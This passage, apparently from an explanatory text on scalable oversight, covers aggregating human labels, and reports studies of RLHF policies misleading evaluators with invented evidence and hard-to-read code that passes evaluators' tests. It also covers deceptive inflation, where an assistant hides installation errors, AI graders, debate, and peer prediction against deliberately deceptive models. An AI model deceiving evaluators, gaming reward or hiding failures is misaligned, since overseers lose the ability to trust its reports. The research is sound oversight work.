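With 100 responses, 100 labels per pair and $\delta = 0.05$, these limits are 0.25 and 0.04. Their ratio grows roughly with $\sqrt{K}$. Different upper limits don't prove that the actual errors differ, but the errors do differ in this example. If the responses are about equally good, the typical error is 0.05 for the general model and 0.007 for the reward model.

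Formenti and colleagues call the argument heuristic, and it favors reward models by assuming that one reward per response describes people's preferences perfectly. In the earlier three-way cycle, a reward model predicts an even split where the true split is two to one. Its error stays at 17 percentage points however many labels it gets, while the general model's error shrinks toward zero. Also, real preference models are neural networks that apply what they learn from one pair to others, so they need fewer labels than the example implies. A developer with few labels and little sign of cycles has good reason to prefer a reward model, but the argument doesn't show which model is better in other cases.

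Developers can also train several models on different parts of the data and look for comparisons on which they disagree. Formenti and colleagues did this with five preference models, using a language model's verdicts as the true preferences. The five models' average prediction was right 92% of the time on the tenth of comparisons where they disagreed least, and 59% of the time on the tenth where they disagreed most. The researchers then trained one policy to write responses and another to write rival responses that would make the five models disagree, so that people could label the resulting comparisons. Training raised the share of comparisons with both strong disagreement and a wrong prediction from 4.4% to 9.6%.

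About half of the errors on the trained policies' comparisons fell below the threshold for strong disagreement, so this search would have missed them. The search is least useful against a bias in the labels. If all five models are trained on labels from people who favor flattering answers, they will all tend to rate the flattering answer higher, and without strong disagreement the search won't select that comparison for review.

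## Judging work that labelers cannot check unaided

An honest labeler may be unable to tell which answer is better. Few people can find a subtle bug in a long program within ten minutes, and a polished wrong answer can look better than a clumsy right one. As with flattering answers, a majority vote can then do worse than a single labeler.

### When a larger majority does worse

Developers usually label a mix of easy and hard questions, which can hide the problem. Suppose labelers are right 90% of the time on the easy half and 45% of the time on the hard half, and their mistakes are independent.

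| Questions | One labeler | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 90% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Hard half | 45% | 37% | 16% |
| All | 67.5% | 68.3% | 57.8% |

Going from one labeler to 11 raises overall accuracy slightly but lowers accuracy on the hard answers. A developer who looks only at the last row would miss that drop and think that voting helps. Beyond 11 labelers, accuracy on the easy answers can hardly improve.

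Voting usually helps in practice. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, recruited more than 420 people without special expertise to answer questions from nine public tests, on subjects from reading comprehension to spotting deceptive AI systems. Excluding one test that was too easy for the AI, individuals were right 43.5% of the time and the majority of three 49.9%. The majority did worse than individuals only on SHADE-Arena, a test of noticing sabotage by AI agents, where it scored 42.2% and they scored 43.8%, but a difference of one item in 64 means little by itself. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), a majority vote of ten volunteers identified none of the 15 responses in which an AI system had followed its instructions. That study was small and deliberately difficult, so it shows that a majority can fail completely but not how often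 this happens.

Accuracy weighting can't correct the problem if the developer measures accuracy on easy questions, as golden questions usually are. In the example above, every labeler would get about 90% of such questions right and receive a log-odds weight of 2.20, but the correct weight for hard questions is −0.20. If three of them agree on a hard question, the developer will put the odds that they are right at 729 to 1, when the actual probability is 35%.

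The ranking of labelers can also change with difficulty. If weights are based on easy questions, a specialist who gets bored and scores 80% on those, but 70% on hard ones, would get less weight than everyone else on the hard questions, where she is the best judge. Xu and colleagues' participants got 79.8% of short factual questions right on their own and 38.3% of graduate-level science questions, but these averages don't show whether the same people did best on both. A developer could find out by paying experts to spend hours answering a small sample of hard questions and then scoring the labelers against those answers.

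### Answers that win approval without being right

Training may add to the difficulty, because a policy is rewarded for any output the reward model scores highly, even if it is wrong. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks. In the first, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and gave them the story and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the second, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run their own tests on it.

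The researchers trained the story model with two reward models, one that imitated people's judgments of arguments from an earlier study and one that imitated votes from Chatbot Arena. They had noticed that people mostly relied on a few simple tests to judge programs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest. The table compares people's verdicts before and after RLHF. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both times.

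| Source of the reward | Rise in approval | Verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that people accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Stories, Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved in any of the three cases. In the first row, evaluators ended up less accurate than a coin toss. If every question were equally hard and evaluators' mistakes were independent, a majority vote of 11 such evaluators would be wrong about 72% of the time.

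The trained story model invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and contradicted itself less often. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and that passed the evaluators' own tests while failing others. The evaluators spent at least as much time on the trained models' answers, so laziness doesn't explain the result. Their stated confidence is much less informative, because the payments encouraged them to claim certainty. An evaluator of programs earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence, $1 for a wrong one, and $2 for being unsure, so someone with no idea could expect $5 by claiming to be certain. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a proper scoring rule, and warn against reading the confidence ratings as probabilities.

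Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since raised a serious objection to the experiment. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they examined the code and found that it had cut the stories very short. For 86% to 88% of the questions, the remaining text was not enough to determine the answer, and the reward model never saw the story at all. The policy therefore couldn't learn to give correct answers, which the reward model couldn't have recognized anyway.

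Chandna and colleagues reran the version based on Arena votes with the full stories, a newer language model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories short again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance, although it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with people or rerun the other two versions, but they found that the code had also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

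The evaluators' error rates remain valid, because people did read those answers and misjudge them. But the experiment is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead, though Chandna and colleagues agree that it could. It mainly shows what happens when a policy can earn reward by sounding right but not by being right. The same situation could arise in work so difficult that neither the policy nor its labelers can find the correct answer.

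### Labelers who see only part of the work

AI systems increasingly search the web, run commands and edit files before they reply, and the person who rates the reply may see little of this. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF learns from such ratings. Let $s$ be what the system did, $o(s)$ the part that the labeler saw, and $G(s)$ the true value of what it did. The labeler has to guess what happened, and $B(s' \mid o(s))$ is the probability they give to each possibility $s'$. The reward model then learns

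$$G_{\text{obs}}(s) = \sum_{s'} B(s' \mid o(s))\, G(s')$$

which is how good the work looks to the labeler. The policy learns to make this number large.

One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can suppress error messages. Suppose the installation fails half the time. To the user, a success is worth 6, a failure with an error message is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −6, and not trying is worth 0. A labeler who sees an empty log thinks there is a 25% chance that the assistant hid a failure and a 75% chance that it never tried, and so gives the log an expected value of −1.5.

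| What the assistant does | True average value | How it looks to the labeler |
|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows any error | 1 | 1 |
| Installs and hides any error | 0 | 2.25 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −1.5 |

Training therefore favors hiding errors, and would stop doing so only if the labeler suspected a hidden failure at least two-thirds of the time. Lang and colleagues call this *deceptive inflation*. Asking 100 more labelers wouldn't help, because they would all see the same empty log.

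The opposite problem is *overjustification*, where a policy gives up too much to look good. If labelers are too suspicious of an empty log, the assistant may learn to print pages of detail that the user doesn't want, to prove that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that if partial information leads training to a policy that isn't truly the best, and the best policy no longer looks best to labelers, the trained policy must show at least one of these two faults. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the labeler sees.

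A developer who knows what labelers believe can account for those beliefs when fitting a reward model to their labels. In four small simulations, ordinary RLHF always chose the wrong policy, while the corrected version chose the right one three times, one of them by luck. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the assistant was suppressing errors, so labels show only the average value of the two cases, even when the developer knows the labeler's beliefs exactly. Outside a simulation, it is also hard to learn what each labeler believes. It may be simpler to give some labelers the complete record, at higher cost, and combine their labels with those of people who see only the result.

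### Sending each question to a person or an AI grader

Developers can also use an AI grader, a language model that judges outputs in place of a person. If people and AI graders make different mistakes, developers can accept an AI grader's judgment when its confidence is high and ask people to judge the other outputs.

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tried this at Google DeepMind with 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Their grader searched the web for evidence and judged whether each sentence was accurate or inaccurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that agreed with it as the grader's confidence. When that share was 62% or less, they instead used the majority verdict of people recruited online.

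Xu and colleagues ran a similar test on much more varied questions, using GPT-5-mini's stated confidence in its own answers. In both studies, people then got AI help with the questions the AI was least confident about.

| Who decides | Jain and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| One unaided person | 75.1% | 43.5% |
| Majority of unaided people | 80.6% | 49.9% |
| AI alone | 87.7% | 68.9% |
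| AI, with unaided people on some low-confidence questions | 89.3% | 69.3% |
| AI, with aided people on some low-confidence questions | 91.3% | 69.3% |

In the first study, people decided only 280 sentences, about one in seven. The AI was right on 60.5% of those and people on 71.3%, and this difference accounts for the whole gain in overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The gain is probably slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy.

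Xu and colleagues chose their cutoffs on separate questions and gained 0.4 percentage points, which is far too small for a study of that size to distinguish from zero. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of questions, so even perfect routing would have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence did not identify those questions either. On the three tests of spotting deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from the wrong ones.

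That result is discouraging for oversight because people and the AI did notice different things. On one of the tests, people were better at catching attempts at social manipulation, while the AI was better at catching technical threats. A developer would need some other signal to decide which cases to send to people.

### What to show the people who get the hard questions

Jain and colleagues also compared nine kinds of help on the 280 low-confidence sentences. Unaided individuals were right 69.3% of the time. Only a list of search results and quotations, with no verdict or reasoning, clearly improved on this, raising accuracy to 73.3%.

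This is because the effect of the assistance depended on whether the AI's own verdict on a sentence was right. Evidence alone raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI was right and didn't significantly change it where the AI was wrong. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong, and these two effects roughly canceled out.

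Another way to help labelers is debate, in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers in the hope that a true claim is easier to defend than a false one. Jain and colleagues tested a simple version with one argument for each side. People did about as well as they did without help, whether or not the AI's own verdict was right, possibly because they ignored the arguments. According to Jain and colleagues' review of earlier work, debate helps when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. They also report that CriticGPT, a model that writes critiques of answers, did better than individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

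*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) studied people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people discussed difficult questions with GPT-4, which was right on 75% of them. Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. Reading them helped when the model was wrong but gave no overall advantage. In the second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

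Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had outperformed both people alone and the model alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to be right. Part of the success may therefore have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. That strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, so it helps less as models improve.

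Help can also stop working as labelers gain experience. When Jain and colleagues later brought back their pool of raters, the accuracy of unaided individuals on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped raters on the low-confidence sentences, and showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy. Routing reached 90.3% with these practised raters working unaided. The 91.3% in the table came from aided raters who could also have taken part before, so practice may explain part of the two-point gain over the first unaided group.

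### Splitting the question

When a question is too hard for a person to check as a whole, they may still be able to check its parts. Xu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini split each question into an average of about nine smaller ones and answer them. People answered the roughly one-fifth on which the model was least confident. The model then combined the answers into a final verdict.

Splitting up the questions worked where the parts were separate. The majority's accuracy rose from 37.5% to 62.5% on questions about long passages and from 45% to 55% on questions that require web searches, but there were only 16 questions of the first kind and 20 of the second. On the three deception tests, accuracy fell to zero. The model had split up the subject of the conversation, for instance by asking whether some gardening advice was correct, so nobody judged whether the AI in the conversation was behaving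 suspiciously.

Xu and colleagues write that splitting improved people's accuracy on the low-confidence questions, but their detailed results show that individuals were less accurate overall with splitting (26.3%) than unaided (28.4%). The method also depends on the model that does the splitting. If that model leaves out the important part, careful answers to the other parts won't reveal the mistake.

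### When every labeler uses the same assistant

An assistant can make each labeler more accurate while making their majority vote less accurate. Suppose 11 labelers are each right 70% of the time and make independent mistakes, so their majority vote is right 92% of the time. The developer gives them an assistant that is right 80% of the time. Each labeler accepts its answer three-quarters of the time and otherwise judges alone.

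Each labeler's accuracy rises to 77.5%, but the majority's falls to 80%, the same as the assistant's. When the assistant is wrong, each labeler has only a 17.5% chance of being right, and the majority almost never is. The developer therefore gains no accuracy by paying 11 labelers instead of using the assistant's answers directly.

Xu and colleagues' figures fit this pattern, although they don't discuss them in these terms. On the low-confidence questions, they showed some people the AI's two most likely answers with an explanation of each. This raised individual accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Without help, taking a majority vote then added another seven points, but with help it added almost nothing:

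| Low-confidence questions | Individuals | Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Shown the AI's two likeliest answers | 38.3% | 38.5% |

We would expect this if aided people were making the same mistakes, but there were only 122 questions, with three people for each. In Jain and colleagues' study, where people saw evidence without a verdict, voting still raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%. The tasks and the number of votes differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Still, it is a good reason to show labelers sources instead of conclusions, and to measure the accuracy of the aggregate as well as of individuals. A developer could also give different labelers different assistants, or record each person's verdict before showing them any help.

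### Scoring models by whether their answers predict each other

Peer prediction, which pays people according to how their reports relate to other people's, can also score AI models when nobody can check their answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use three roles. Several participant models answer the same question. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one participant (the target) is to give the answer it gave. The expert then reads another participant's answer (the source) and estimates again. The source's score is

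$$\log P(\text{target's answer} \mid \text{source's answer}) - \log P(\text{target's answer})$$

added up over all targets and experts. For example, suppose a target says that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the expert had given that answer a 40% chance. If reading the source's answer raises the estimate to 80%, the source scores 0.69. If the source says Sydney and the estimate falls to 20%, it scores −0.69. The expert doesn't need to know the capital of Australia. It only has to judge which answers tend to go together.

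To test this as a training signal, Qiu and colleagues first fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then had four copies of a model of the same size answer questions from 85 subjects, and instructed one copy to deceive. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question and trained the damaged model on 120,000 such pairs with DPO. This restored most of its lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. The pairs worked better than those chosen by a seven-billion-parameter model that judged the answers directly.

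In other tests, direct judges did worse than random guessing at telling honest from deceptive models when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judges' size. Peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. Training on peer prediction scores made little difference to ordinary models that hadn't learned to deceive. The experiment therefore shows that the method can undo a fault that researchers deliberately introduced, but not that it makes an ordinary model more truthful.

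The theory guarantees that a participant can't gain by being the only one to lie. In its basic form it assumes a *shared prior*, meaning that all participants and experts agree beforehand on how likely every combination of answers is. Models trained on different data won't agree on this. A second theorem drops the assumption if there are enough participants and experts, all drawn from the same population. The number of each must be at least

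$$\frac{16\,C}{\epsilon}\, \log\left(\frac{C}{\epsilon} + \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\delta}\right), \qquad \text{where } C = I_0 + L_0$$

Here $I_0$ limits how much one answer can reveal about another, $L_0$ limits how far the priors can differ, and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible answers. If the formula's requirement is met, then with probability $1-\delta$ nobody can gain more than $\epsilon$ by lying. When $I_0$ and $L_0$ are both 1, there are four possible answers, $\epsilon$ is 0.1 and $\delta$ is 0.05, the formula requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert, so its success is empirical evidence, with little support from the theorem.

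The guarantee also concerns honesty, not correctness. A model that believes Sydney is Australia's capital should say so. If most participants share that belief, their answers predict each other well, and the model that says Canberra may get the lowest score. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed source can still help, because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others go wrong. This works only if the answer explains the common mistake and an expert can use the explanation. The theorems don't cover models that coordinate their lies, which is a real possibility when the participants are copies of one model.

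### Checking AI graders against people

AI graders don't end the need for human labels. Jain and colleagues note that people's input helps train these graders and that people's judgments are used to evaluate them. On questions of preference, people are also the standard a grader has to match.

On hard questions of fact, however, agreement with people can be a misleading measure of a grader's accuracy. Suppose the labelers' majority answer is right on 80.6% of sentences, as in Jain and colleagues' study, and a grader is right on 87.7% and makes its mistakes independently. The two would agree on only 73% of sentences. A second grader that copied the majority perfectly, mistakes included, would agree with it on 100%. A developer who chose the grader that agreed more with people would pick the less accurate one and then apply people's mistakes to far more outputs than people could label.

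Thorough automatic checks avoid this problem where they exist. Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to pass the two simplest tests. When the researchers instead trained models on whether answers were correct, using the full set of tests for programs, the models became more accurate and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. For work that no program can test, the closest substitute is to check both the labelers and the graders against a small set of questions that experts have answered without a time limit.
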